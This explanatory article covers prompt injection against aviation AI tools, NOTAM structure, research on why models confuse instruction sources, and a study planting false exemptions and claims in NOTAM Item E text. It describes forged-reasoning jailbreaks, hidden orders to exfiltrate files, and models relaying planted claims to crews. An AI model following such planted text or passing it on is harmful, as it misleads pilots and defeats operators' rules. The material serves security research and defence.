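# Overriding safety instructions in aviation AI systems, and the limits of system-prompt controls

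## Safety rules in a prompt and where aviation uses them

A large language model is a program that continues text by predicting which words are likely to come next. A company that builds a product on such a model, such as a briefing tool for pilots, usually leaves the model unchanged and writes instructions for it in ordinary language. The product's software places these instructions, called the system prompt, before everything else the model reads. The system prompt sets the model's task and rules, including safety instructions meant to prevent unsafe output or action. One such instruction might be that the tool must never describe a closed runway as usable.

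The tool then also takes in users' questions, official notices, weather reports and transcripts of radio calls. Nearly all of this text is honest, but someone who can insert a few sentences into it can sometimes steer the model away from the operator's rules, because the model processes the rules and the inserted sentences in the same calculation. Aviation is a good place to study this problem because many of its messages pair strict codes with free text, so a tester can check what a model reported about a runway against a code with little ambiguity.

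### How a deployed model receives its input

The software around the model first cuts all text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each one for a number from a fixed list. The model takes in the whole sequence and computes a probability for every token that could come next:

p(next token | all tokens so far)

The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the calculation again, until the answer is complete. The sequence the model works from at any moment is its context. The operator's rules, the user's question and any documents are joined in this single sequence, as numbers of the same kind.

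The software inserts role markers into this sequence to show where the operator's text, the user's message and the output of a tool each begin. These markers are special tokens that ordinary typing does not produce. A tool is any program whose results the model can request, such as a database search.

Suppose a dispatcher, the person on the ground who plans an airline's flights, asks about conditions at an airport. The context starts with a marker for system text and the operator's rules, followed by a marker for a user message and the dispatcher's question. The model produces a request for current notices, and the software runs the search and adds the results to the context after a marker for tool output. The model then writes its answer from all of this text. Developers train models to treat these sections differently and to give the operator's rules the most weight, but this is a learned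 tendency, and the markers label the sections without isolating them from each other.

In *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge the safety of traffic at Half Moon Bay, a Californian airport without a control tower, and printed their system prompt in full. The prompt tells the model to act as an automated safety monitor, defines two labels (nominal and danger), lists the radio calls that pilots must make, and sets the format of the answer. Its safety instruction is cautious, requiring the model to choose danger "whenever there is any conflict, communication gap, or unsafe condition". The model also receives a weather report and a transcript of pilots' radio calls, so words spoken on the frequency end up in the same context as the rule for judging them.

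### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is input crafted to make a model follow it against the intent of the operator or the user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the input into the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the input arrives in material the model reads, such as a document or the output of a tool. The attacker may never touch the conversation, and the user need not do anything unusual. "Planted text" here means injected words inside otherwise genuine material. Brooker (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment*, credits the idea of indirect injection to 2023 work by Greshake and colleagues.

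The indirect form is probably the greater worry in aviation. Pilots and dispatchers who use a briefing tool have good reason to want correct answers, but the notices it reads come from originators in every country, under oversight that Brooker describes as uneven.

Developers train a model to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, whoever deploys it and whatever the system prompt contains. A jailbreak is wording that gets round those refusals. Prompt injection works against instructions that exist only in the context, written there by an operator or a user. People often call prompt injection a "jailbreak" too, and the categories overlap, since planted text can contain a jailbreak. Brooker included a role-play jailbreak among the attacks in the study.

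A report that a runway is open contains nothing that a model has learned to refuse. The statement is ordinary and usually true, but it is dangerous when a code a few lines earlier in the notice marks the runway as closed. A model could refuse every harmful request a tester thinks of and still pass the false report to a crew, so an operator should not rely much on a good score on jailbreak tests.

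### How a NOTAM is built

That code belongs to a NOTAM, an official notice to pilots and dispatchers about a hazard or a change, such as a closed runway, a broken landing aid or a crane near an approach path. The volume is large. Brooker cites figures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the format: some 35,000 notices are active on any given day, and states issued more than 1.7 million in 2020. Here is an invented one, for an invented airport, with nothing wrong in it:

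```
(A0417/26 NOTAMN
Q) XXAA/QMRLC/IV/NBO/A/000/999/4500N03000W005
A) XXAB
B) 2612070600
C) 2612111800
E) RWY 09/27 CLSD DUE TO RESURFACING.)
```

The first line gives the notice's number, 417 in series A for 2026, and its type. The Q line gives the subject and condition in fixed letters. XXAA is the region of airspace. In QMRLC, MR stands for a runway and LC for closed; a closed taxiway would be QMXLC, and an instrument landing system out of service would be QICAS. The remaining groups give the traffic the notice concerns (here both instrument and visual flights), its purpose, its scope (A for an aerodrome), the lower and upper height limits, and a position with a radius in nautical miles.

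Item A identifies the airport. Items B and C give the start and end of validity as year, month, day, hour and minute in universal time, so this closure runs from 06:00 on 7 December 2026 to 18:00 on 11 December. Item E is a free-text field that repeats the coded content in abbreviated plain language and usually adds something the codes cannot hold, in this case the reason. Human readers and older systems still depend on it, so it remains in use alongside newer, fully structured formats.

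NOTAMN marks a new notice. If the resurfacing overran, the airport would have to issue a separate replacement notice (NOTAMR), and if the crew finished early, it would issue a separate cancellation (NOTAMC). Under ICAO's rules, as Brooker sets them out, a new notice cannot cancel or reverse its own coded condition inside Item E. A genuine reopening of runway 09/27 therefore never appears as an extra sentence after the word RESURFACING. A careful human reader who knows the rule would query such a sentence at once.

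The offices that publish NOTAMs check who sent a notice and whether its format is valid, but not whether the meaning of the text in Item E matches the code. Text planted in that field can therefore pass through without altering any coded part of the message. When Brooker put such text into real notices, all seven language models tested passed some of it on.

### Language models in aviation operations

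Brooker reports that vendors are already building language models into tools for briefing, documentation and operational support. Models are attractive for NOTAM briefing because they can read Item E as well as the codes and give a pilot or dispatcher a short summary of what matters for one flight. The outside text here is Item E, and the pilot or dispatcher acts on the summary. They may not go back to the original notices, since the tool is meant to save them that reading.

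Lufthansa Group describes a narrower use, an idea from a hackathon on ChatGPT, in which a language model would translate NOTAM text into machine-readable form for another program. A person who reads a strange sentence in a summary may stop and query it, but a well-formed record marked "open" gives the program no similar sign of an error.

Maintenance is the second field, and Lufthansa is prominent there too. In August 2025, the group presented its investigation of a troubleshooting assistant built on a language model at a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) conference in Cologne. The work falls under an Innovation Partnership Contract, through which the agency explores new technology with a company (EASA, 2025). The agency's summary does not list the documents the assistant draws on, but a related programme suggests they may include work instructions. *Lufthansa Technik, Microsoft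 to partner on AI in aircraft maintenance* (Taylor, 2024) reports that the group's maintenance company planned more than 50 uses of AI, including analysing work instructions and images with large language models, and hoped to cut time on the ground by 5 to 10 per cent.

Such text comes mostly from manufacturers and the airline's own engineers, a much smaller and better-known group than the originators of NOTAMs, so a stranger would find it harder to insert anything into it. But a manual stays in use for a long time, so a planted passage could keep misleading people long after a NOTAM would have expired. The person who acts on the output is presumably the mechanic or engineer looking for the fault. Lufthansa's software company had TÜV SÜD and Calvin Risk assess its AI Maintenance Assistant for compliance with the EU's AI Act, according to Computer & Automation's *How legally compliant is AI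 in maintenance?*.

For assistants in the cockpit and at the controller's desk the public record is less clear. Two European research projects, JARVIS and DARWIN, come up often in this connection. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists three assistants under JARVIS:

- one for pilots, intended to help reduced crews and eventually a single pilot;
- one for controllers, covering conflicts between aircraft, errors of syntax in flight plans and short-term traffic forecasts;
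- one for airports, with tasks such as detecting intrusions and following the turnaround of aircraft.

The first two are meant to reach technology readiness level 4, which on the EU's scale means validation in a laboratory. The airport assistant is meant to reach level 6, which means demonstration in a relevant environment.

The German Aerospace Center tested the pilots' assistant with 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator in September and October 2025. Each pilot handled three flight situations, once with the assistant and once without it. During taxi and take-off, the assistant tracked the pilot's exchanges with air traffic control and helped with instructions and clearances (DLR, 2025). The outside material it takes in is therefore what a controller says over the radio, and the pilot acts on its output.

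The DARWIN partners have completed a first series of crewed flights with an AI-based digital co-pilot and simulated emergencies, according to DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*. The pilot stays in the loop there too. Honeywell leads the flight work, and SESAR JU's *DARWIN* lists the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Pipistrel and Eurocontrol as the partners, with a project period from June 2023 to May 2026.

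It is unclear whether either project uses a language model. The German Aerospace Center writes of "various AI algorithms" in the JARVIS assistant, and neither CORDIS nor EASA identifies a language model in either project. Software that follows radio calls must convert speech into a form it can process, but a speech recogniser and conventional code would be enough for that. If a system has no language model, prompt injection in the sense used above does not apply to it, although false radio calls could still mislead it.

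Some research prototypes for controllers use language models, and Darrell and colleagues describe two in their review of earlier work. CHATATC is a conversational system that Abdulhak and colleagues trained further on more than 80,000 records of ground delay programs, in which the authorities hold flights on the ground because their destination is congested. Traffic managers ask it about past practice, so the text it works from comes largely from official archives. The other prototype, by Andriuškevičius and Sun, resolves conflicts among several aircraft in a simulated airspace by calling functions. No person checks the model's output before it affects the simulated aircraft, so this is the only case in this group where a misled model would act rather than advise.

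The Half Moon Bay study shows what advice at an airport without a tower might look like. Pilots there announce their positions to each other on a shared frequency, and no controller separates them. Darrell and colleagues combine the task instructions, the weather report, the aircraft's broadcast tracks, a machine transcript of the radio calls and an image of the chart in one prompt. The model returns a label, a confidence figure and one sentence of reasoning. The study analyzes flights after they end, so a safety analyst would read the output first, but the researchers designed the reasoning sentence so that software could also show it directly to pilots.

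Their main test used only the weather and radio text, in 94 invented scenarios with honest inputs. In its best configuration, each of the six models had an F1 score (an average that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms) above 0.85. GPT-5.4, in its best configuration, missed none of the 63 dangerous scenarios but raised the alarm on 10 of the 31 safe ones, while the small open model Mistral-7B raised no false alarms but missed 9 dangers. These errors occurred without any attempt to deceive the models, so they are the baseline for measuring the effect of an attack. The robustness tests that the researchers list cover transcription quality, audio noise and gaps in the transcript. They did not include planted text, although anyone with a suitable radio can transmit on the frequency.

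Brooker reports no attacks on working systems. Brooker ran each model by itself through its programming interface, with no dispatcher, crew or monitoring, and offers the routes by which planted text might enter aviation data as illustrations. Such tests can show an operator what a model is liable to do once the text reaches it, but they don't measure how often anyone has tried this against a tool in service.

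### SMART: traffic planning with AI of an unstated kind

Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), the best-known AI system in American aviation, works rather differently. It is a planning tool of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. It uses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and the state of the airspace to predict traffic flow and look for conflicts and bottlenecks before flights depart. It then recommends routes and departure times, and revises them as conditions change. Typically, it would advise whether a group of flights should leave a little later to avoid a crowded sector in the afternoon.

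The agency gave the contract to a small company, Air Space Intelligence, in June 2026, together with a larger data platform for its national command center. FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes SMART as an enhancement within that platform. Limited use began around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026, as the first stage of a national rollout. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, reports about 200 data streams, and NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports a cost of $875 million and a start at three major airports. The controllers' union told NPR that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool.

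Two groups of people stand between SMART and an aircraft. Officials at the command center in Virginia pass its recommendations to towers and other facilities, where controllers can heed or ignore them, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026). The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, says controllers also remain responsible for the safe separation of aircraft.

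The agency has not said in these documents whether SMART contains a language model. The fact sheet has only the words "Using AI", and the June announcement credits the wider platform with "real-time predictive modeling". Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, describes the company's earlier product, Flyways, as software that analyses data on traffic, wind and weather to predict what will happen during a flight. Alaska Airlines has used Flyways since 2021, and its dispatchers still choose the route. These descriptions fit a forecasting and optimisation system with no language model, but they don't rule one out, since a developer could add one to summarise forecasts or read notices without changing the public description much.

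The answer matters for security because planted text can't manipulate a forecasting program that takes in only figures and codes. An attacker would have to falsify the data instead. If some part of SMART does pass the free text of a NOTAM to a language model, that part has the same weakness as a briefing tool, and the planner who reviews its recommendation might see no sign of the planted sentence that influenced it.

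## Why planted text can override a written rule

A safety instruction in a system prompt works only by changing how likely each next token is, and so does a sentence in a notice. Training usually gives the operator's instruction a much stronger effect, but planted text can sometimes override it.

### Rules and data in one calculation

The model begins by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It uses one table for this, so a given token starts as the same vector whether it stands in the operator's rule or in Item E of a notice. The model then revises all the vectors, layer after layer. In the step called attention, it revises the vector at one position by adding up contributions from that position and the ones before it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this sum into two parts for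 a position c that affects the model's decision:

```
update at c  =  sum of a(c,j) · W · h(j)  over trusted positions j
             +  sum of a(c,j) · W · h(j)  over untrusted positions j
```

Here h(j) is the current vector at position j, and W is a grid of numbers fixed after training. The weight a(c,j) is the share of attention that position j receives, which the model recomputes for each text. The operator's rule contributes through the trusted positions and the notice through the untrusted ones, but only the total passes to the next layer.

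Training can teach the model to give little weight to an order inside a notice, but nothing in the standard design holds that weight at zero. A developer could not set every weight on the notice to zero, because the tool has to read the notice to summarise it. The role markers don't change this, because they act only by influencing the vectors of the text that follows them.

### How a model tells who is speaking

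Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the markers determine which role a model assigns to a passage. This is hard to tell from ordinary conversations, because the text after a user marker also reads like something a user would write. So for each model, they took 250 passages of non-conversational web text and placed each one, unchanged, after each of five markers: system, user, tool output, the model's answer, and the private reasoning that many models write before they answer.

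They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vector at one token and estimates a probability for each role:

P(role | vector at token t)

All five copies had the same wording, so the probe could learn only how the markers change the vectors. If the markers alone determined the probe's output, its accuracy should have dropped to chance when they were removed.

The researchers tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, using a short conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85 per cent, while the user's text scored 3 per cent. Without any markers, the reasoning still scored 83 per cent. When the researchers placed the whole conversation after a user marker, the reasoning scored 85 per cent again, and its user score was only 2 per cent. Writing style had the same internal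 effect as the marker, and a stronger effect when the two disagreed.

In an indirect injection, text that reads like a user's request conflicts with the marker that labels it as tool output. Ye and colleagues reproduced this conflict in four open models by placing messages from 200 real conversations behind a tool marker. The user score should have fallen to nearly zero, but it stayed between 76 and 88 per cent, and the tool score never passed 20 per cent. An attacker therefore does not need to forge a marker. Forging one would be difficult anyway, as Ye and colleagues explain in a plain-language account of the work, because providers' software breaks a typed imitation into ordinary tokens.

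For the system role, position seems to matter most. In gpt-oss-20b, unmarked text at the very start of the context had a system score close to 100 per cent, and the score fell steadily with distance from the start. A properly marked system prompt that began at the hundredth token scored about 5 per cent. In 160 prompts where the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, the ratio of system score to user score predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUC of 0.74 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.59 for length alone. This suggests that a safety instruction far down a long system prompt may carry less weight than its author expects. However, the result comes from one model, and Ye and colleagues caution that developers train for system prompts in very different ways.

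In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had already asked whether training teaches models to tell roles apart or merely to recognise known triggers. Ye and colleagues take up the same distinction. A model that perceives the role of a web page can ignore any order in it, however the attacker words it, whereas one that has only memorised typical attacks will miss an unfamiliar one.

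### Success rates and the question of cause

To test whether the confusion has consequences, Ye and colleagues added false reasoning, written in the target model's style, to 313 harmful requests from a standard test. Six OpenAI models complied with 0 to 4 per cent of the unaltered requests, and OpenAI's published figures for ordinary jailbreaks fall in the same range. When the false reasoning was added, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied with more than 80 per cent, and the three GPT-5 models with 17 to 52 per cent.

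The style of the forgeries mattered much more than the quality of their arguments. Absurd justifications succeeded 60 per cent of the time and plausible ones 63 per cent, but when another model rewrote the forgeries in plainer prose and kept the argument, success fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

In another test, an agent (a model that carries out a task by running commands) had to summarise a web page containing a hidden order to send a private file to a stranger. The order alone worked 0 to 2 per cent of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26 per cent of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56 and 70 per cent on every model.

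The experiment most similar to a poisoned notice used no forged reasoning. The researchers used the same hidden command in 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b and changed only the text around it, including plain statements about who had written the command. They then grouped the attempts by the command's user score. The success rate was 2 per cent in the lowest-scoring group and 70 per cent in the highest. The score still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role claimed in the surrounding text.

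These rates describe models from 2025. Ye and colleagues wrote that by June 2026 the leading closed models could mostly resist forged reasoning. They suspect that those models have learned to discount text that sounds like reasoning, including their own, without getting better at identifying its source. This remains untested on the commercial models an airline might buy, because the probes need access to a model's internal vectors and the researchers applied them only to open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters.

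The cause is also in some doubt. Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses, repeated the main experiments with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card and found effects in the same direction. He then changed the model's internal vectors while leaving the text as it was. Pushing the vectors along the probe's reasoning direction barely altered the success rate. Pushing them along a direction chosen for its link to compliance also had little effect, so the method was too weak to settle the question. Replacing the vectors of the whole forged passage cut success from 75 to 25 per cent on 16 requests, but random changes of the same size cut it just as much.

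Mogford also found that the reasoning score lost its predictive power among attacks written in one style, which would be consistent with the score merely accompanying the real cause. One of the study's authors replied that the experiment with the fixed command gives cleaner evidence, because rewriting a forgery changes many things at once. The dispute matters less to an operator than to a researcher, because changing only the style or the framing changed the success rate, and the attacker controls both.

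### Telephones, databases and the case for an inherent weakness

In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, compares language models to the old telephone network. In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls, and a toy whistle from a cereal box produced that tone. AT&T could change its tones or keep them secret, but callers could always try other sounds because their voices travelled on the same line as the signals that controlled the switch. Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, fixed this by moving the control signals to a channel callers could not reach. Schneier argues that language models have the same flaw but no such fix.

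The argument has four premises:

1. The operator's rules and the outside text pass through one calculation.
2. No fixed part of that calculation keeps them apart. The model infers the difference, partly from features that an attacker can write.
3. The outside text must be able to affect the answer, or the tool would have no use.
4. An attacker can word a message in unlimited ways, and training covers only some of them.

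Training alone therefore cannot guarantee that the rule will hold against every text. The attention sum supports the premise about a shared calculation, and the role measurements support the premise about inference. Schneier mainly emphasizes that outside text has to affect the model. People want a model to change what it does in response to what it reads, and prompt injection exploits that ability.

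Databases show what a full fix looks like. SQL is the language in which programs query most databases. Suppose a program finds notices by pasting whatever airport code a user types into a line of SQL. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a code may get the database to run it, and this is SQL injection. In a parameterised query, the programmer sends the database a line with a gap in it:

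```
SELECT item_e FROM notams WHERE airport = ?
```

The database engine determines what operation this line requires before it processes the user's text, which it then uses only as a value to compare with the airport column. If somebody types a command, the engine looks for an airport of that name and finds none. The protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

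Placing each notice in a labelled slot does not separate data from commands for a language model as it does for a database. A database engine has a grammar that fixes which parts of a line are commands, whereas a model has no such grammar and processes the label as more tokens. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made this point in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, writing that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". Marking data or training models to rank their sources can lower the risk, but the model still has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. David C prefers to compare the model to a deputy who has real powers and whom an outsider can always confuse.

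Pant and colleagues turn the argument into a theorem. Imagine taking a vector from inside the model and guessing whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

P(error) = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of vectors lie. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best possible guesser is wrong once in a hundred times, and only a TV of exactly 1 brings the error to zero. For the vectors at the start of the calculation, some overlap is certain, because rules and notices share words. The later vectors already reflect their context, and for these Pant and colleagues assume an overlap. The role measurements make the assumption plausible, but the theorem does not prove it for any particular trained model.

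One possible defense is another program that cleans the text before the model reads it. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that if such a program leaves every safe prompt unchanged and never turns a tiny change in the input into a jump in the output, it must also leave some prompts exactly on the boundary of safety unchanged. A series of safe prompts can come ever closer to a boundary prompt. The program returns each of them unchanged, and since its output cannot jump, it must return the boundary prompt unchanged too. The result is narrow because it concerns a borderline prompt, which may do little harm, and does not cover a program that can reject a suspicious notice outright.

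### How much the argument establishes

The argument means that a written rule can't be guaranteed to hold, but it doesn't establish how often one will fail. Aviation already relies on parts that sometimes fail, provided the rate is low enough and something else catches the failure. Models' learned priorities among instructions have also improved. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, report that one short stock phrase could defeat any system prompt on OpenAI's leading models from September 2022 to July 2024. OpenAI then began training its models to rank instructions by source. By late 2025, in the tests described above, an ordinary hidden order rarely worked on most of the models that Ye and colleagues attacked.

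However, a low failure rate is less reassuring when an attacker can search for failures than when they occur by chance, as in an engine. The attacker can try one wording after another and use only the best. If each wording had one chance in a thousand of succeeding and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Someone planning to plant text in a notice could make those attempts in private, on any publicly available model. A test with a fixed list of attacks will therefore tend to overstate how well a defence works.

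Expert opinion on whether prompt injection can be solved is less settled than some headlines suggest. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune (2025). In January 2026, Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* called the problem "unsolvable", but its next paragraph says that nobody knows how much of it is inherent and how much comes from the way developers train models. The later statement seems closer to the truth, because the weakness belongs to a design in which trusted and untrusted text share one calculation. Pant and colleagues' theorem excludes any model that processes the two separately or blocks attention between them.

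They also exclude systems in which a program outside the model decides which actions to allow, and this exclusion matters more to an operator who has to use today's models. A weakness in the model does not necessarily make the whole system unsafe. David C advises developers to put most of their effort into ordinary software that limits what the system can do, and suggests that a model reading a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. He adds that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

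OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most known attempts to make ChatGPT leak private information fail because the model refuses. When the model complies, separate software checks whether information from the conversation is about to be sent to an outsider, and either blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it.

A briefing tool is harder to protect by limiting its actions, because it sends nothing to strangers and has few privileges to remove. The danger is in the text a pilot reads, and a limit on actions would not catch a summary that calls a closed runway open. To catch that error, the outside software has to check the answer against another record of the runway.

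### Obeying a command and believing a falsehood

Planted text can mislead a model with an order or a false claim. In the invented notice that closes runway 09/27 for resurfacing, an attacker could plant an order to leave the closure out of the summary, or a false report that the work had finished early. Here, a model "obeys" the order if its output follows it and "believes" the report if its output treats it as true, whatever happens inside the model. Either failure could give the crew the same wrong summary, but the two need different defences.

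An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of instructions so that a model doesn't obey orders from sources without the authority to give them. If it worked perfectly, the model would recognise that the order came from a notice, which has no such authority. The hierarchy would not protect against the false report, because the report contains no instruction. Ye and colleagues write that outside material "should be incorporated, but never obeyed", and a model that includes the false report in its summary follows that rule exactly. This would be true even if the model always knew which text came from where.

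Parameterised queries have this limit too. They prevent a false entry from running as a command, but the database will still store the entry and return it to anyone who asks. Pant and colleagues want a secure model's decisions about refusals, tools and memory to stay the same when an attacker merely re-encodes a message or pads it with meaningless characters. That property would not help against a lie either, because a lie changes the meaning of a message, and decisions may still change with meaning.

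Many attacks combine the two failures. OpenAI describes an email, reported to it in 2025, that told ChatGPT's assistant to send an employee's details to an outside address and falsely stated that the assistant had full authorisation, which made the order look legitimate. The attack worked in half of the tests. In its advice to users, OpenAI gives a simpler hypothetical case, in which misinformation in an email leads an agent to find and share someone's bank statements. The aviation equivalent is an invented exemption or regulation. A crew that reads it in a briefing may take it for permission, even if the model has carried out no order.

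OpenAI reports that models have become less vulnerable to plain commands and that effective attacks now look more like the tricks people play on each other. In its view, screening incoming text for these attacks is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. As models are better trained on whose instructions to follow, believable falsehoods will therefore probably make up a growing share of successful attacks.

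A written rule can also help against falsehoods if it tells the model which evidence to prefer. Brooker wrote attacks in the style of real notices, with claims that contradicted the Q line. A system-prompt rule that Item E cannot override the Q line held in all five commercial models on the attacks written after the rule. This worked because each notice contained both the planted claim and the code that contradicted it. If an attacker forged an entire cancellation with matching codes, the notice would contain no contradiction, and only a second source, such as the airport itself, could expose the forgery.

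## An experiment with planted text in notices to pilots

Brooker ran the NOTAM study in two phases. The first used invented notices and crude attacks. The second used real American notices and false claims written in the ordinary style of a NOTAM. Most of the commercial models resisted the crude attacks, but none of them fully resisted the plausible ones.

### The attacker and the task

The attacker in this study can only add words to Item E. The coded fields stay unchanged, so the notice remains valid, and the attacker cannot alter the model or its system prompt. The access might come from a legitimate right to publish, a hijacked account or a malicious insider. Even in one country, many people have the right to publish. FAA's *Notice to Airmen (NOTAM)* (2026), the order that governs American notices, lists seven kinds of accountable organisation, including airport managers, military airfields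 and facilities outside the federal government.

The attacker wants the tool to make a flight look safer than it is. Brooker leaves out the forged cancellation mentioned earlier.

In both phases, the model read a handful of notices and assessed the safety of one airport. Brooker looked for two failures, understated verdicts and relay. An understated verdict is a safety rating lower than the real restriction requires, and in Phase 2 the Q line's code sets that requirement. Relay means passing planted text on to the crew as if it were genuine. Either failure can happen without the other. For example, a model can rate a restriction correctly and still tell the crew about an invented exemption.

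### Invented notices and crude attacks

For Phase 1, Brooker generated notices from 12 templates across 23 American airports. Most prompts contained five notices, one of which carried the planted text. The notices were simplified records with a location, a category and a description, but no Q line. The 12 planted texts came from an earlier automated search for wording that worked against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The planted texts had visible oddities, such as an invented regulation, an invented exemption code or a ready-made answer for the model to copy.

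Every attacked prompt had a matched control, the same prompt without the planted text, which gives the baseline of ordinary errors. Brooker reports the difference between the two:

lift = share of attacked outputs that fail − share of control outputs that fail

The main runs used two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's qwen3-32b. Brooker used language models to score the same outputs under three definitions of "compromised".

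| What counts as compromised | Attacked | Control | Lift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rating understates a real restriction | 29.9% | 4.2% | 25.7 |
| The safety conclusion adopts the planted text | 43.2% | 7.4% | 35.8 |
| The rating is understated, or the output relays planted text | 75.9% | 4.4% | 71.5 |

The lift nearly triples from the strictest definition to the broadest, and relay accounts for almost all of the increase. In 46 per cent of attacked outputs, the model passed on planted text without understating the rating. The control rate barely changes because a clean notice contains nothing to relay. Judges marked relay in 2 of 997 controls, compared with 752 of 995 attacked outputs.

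In 84 per cent of the outputs that relayed planted content, that content was an invented regulation, exemption, protocol or directive. In the rest, it was a false statement of fact. The models rejected or flagged the planted text in only 9.3 per cent of attacked outputs.

Brooker found that hiding the poisoned notice among a larger number of genuine ones had no measurable effect. Wording that claimed operational or regulatory standing raised the middle measure in the table by 10.7 points over a plain version of the same attack, but did not change the number of understated ratings. Across seven of the open models, from 8 to 120 billion parameters, between 53 and 64 per cent of attacks succeeded, with no trend by size, although this comparison had no matched controls.

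In one variant, a fault in the test generator left nearly all the prompts without a notice for the airport in question, so the right answer was that the model had no data. The two open models nevertheless reported normal conditions there 87 per cent of the time with planted text and 91 per cent of the time without it. Without the controls, the 87 per cent figure would have looked like evidence of a very successful attack.

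### Two pilots and two standards of failure

Judging whether an output has failed when it relays the planted text but still gives a correct rating requires knowledge of aviation, so Brooker asked two professional pilots. They labelled 142 outputs from the two open models, 100 from attacked prompts and 42 from controls, without knowing which were which or how the other pilot had labelled them. Brooker then dropped five controls that contained an implausible notice. The stricter pilot judged 80 per cent of the attacked outputs compromised, and the more lenient pilot 25 per cent. The two gave the same label in 47 per cent of cases. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.21.

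The pilots disagreed mostly about the 48 outputs in which the model passed the planted text's claim of authority on to the crew. The stricter pilot marked 98 per cent of these as compromised, and the lenient pilot marked 14 per cent.

One output concerned a Newark notice that said a tower frequency was out of service and gave its replacement. The planted text added an invented exemption for flights under visual rules. qwen3-32b reported the frequency change correctly and rated it high risk, but then recommended briefing all pilots on the exemption. The stricter pilot labeled this output compromised, while the lenient pilot labeled it defended and kept that label after learning that the exemption was planted.

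The lenient pilot judged each output by whether the planted text made the safety assessment worse. If the rating and the real restrictions are right, and the invented text loosens nothing, the crew has no reason to do anything dangerous. This standard also separates the worst failures from minor ones. An operator can learn little about how much danger the tool creates from a count that treats a stray exemption code the same as a closed runway reported as open.

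The stricter pilot judged the output by what reached the crew. A NOTAM contains facts, not recommendations, so an aviation system should recognise text that doesn't belong in one and either flag it or disclaim it. By this standard, the Newark output had already failed, whatever its rating. The standard also makes practical sense, because a crew that has read about an exemption may decide to use it later in the flight, when nobody is looking at the rating any more.

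To check whether the lenient pilot had simply missed the planted text, Brooker showed both pilots eight relay cases again with the planted words marked. The stricter pilot still rated all eight as compromised. The lenient pilot changed two from defended to compromised and kept six as defended. Missing the planted text therefore explains a little of the gap between the pilots, and their different standards explain most of it, although Brooker chose clear examples and eight cases is a small sample.

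The figures of 80 and 25 per cent also overstate how much the pilots disagreed about the attack's effect. The stricter pilot marked 35 per cent of the clean controls as compromised, for faults such as wrong operational advice, invented facts and airports declared safe without data. The lenient pilot marked none. Both pilots found that planted text made the outputs worse. After the control rates are subtracted, the increase is 45 points for the stricter pilot and 25 for the lenient one, with overlapping 95 per cent intervals (27 to 62 and 16 to 34).

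Brooker reports the two standards separately and leaves the choice to the operator, but notes that the stricter one has a clear rationale. The right choice probably depends on how the output is used. A false exemption in the summary does no harm if another program takes only the rating. If a crew reads the summary, the stricter standard seems better, because the crew cannot tell which sentence came from an attacker.

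### Why the crude attacks failed on commercial models

Brooker gave the same invented notices to four commercial models, and three showed no effect. On the scenarios that named a real runway, a majority of three judges found GPT-6.2 Astra compromised in none of the attacked outputs or controls. Claude Haiku 5.5 was compromised in 1.9 per cent of both, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.2 per cent of attacked outputs and 3.8 per cent of controls. These three models rejected or flagged the planted text in 87 to 97 per cent of attacked outputs. The fourth, GPT-6 Luna, was compromised in 15.9 per cent of attacked outputs and none of the controls, and relayed planted text in about three outputs in ten.

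These results are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because the search selected the texts for their effect on one small open model and nobody adapted them to the commercial ones. The texts also had the kind of oddities that developers train models to treat as suspicious. The experiment shows that those 12 texts do not transfer to three of the models, but it is little evidence about how well a text written for those models would work.

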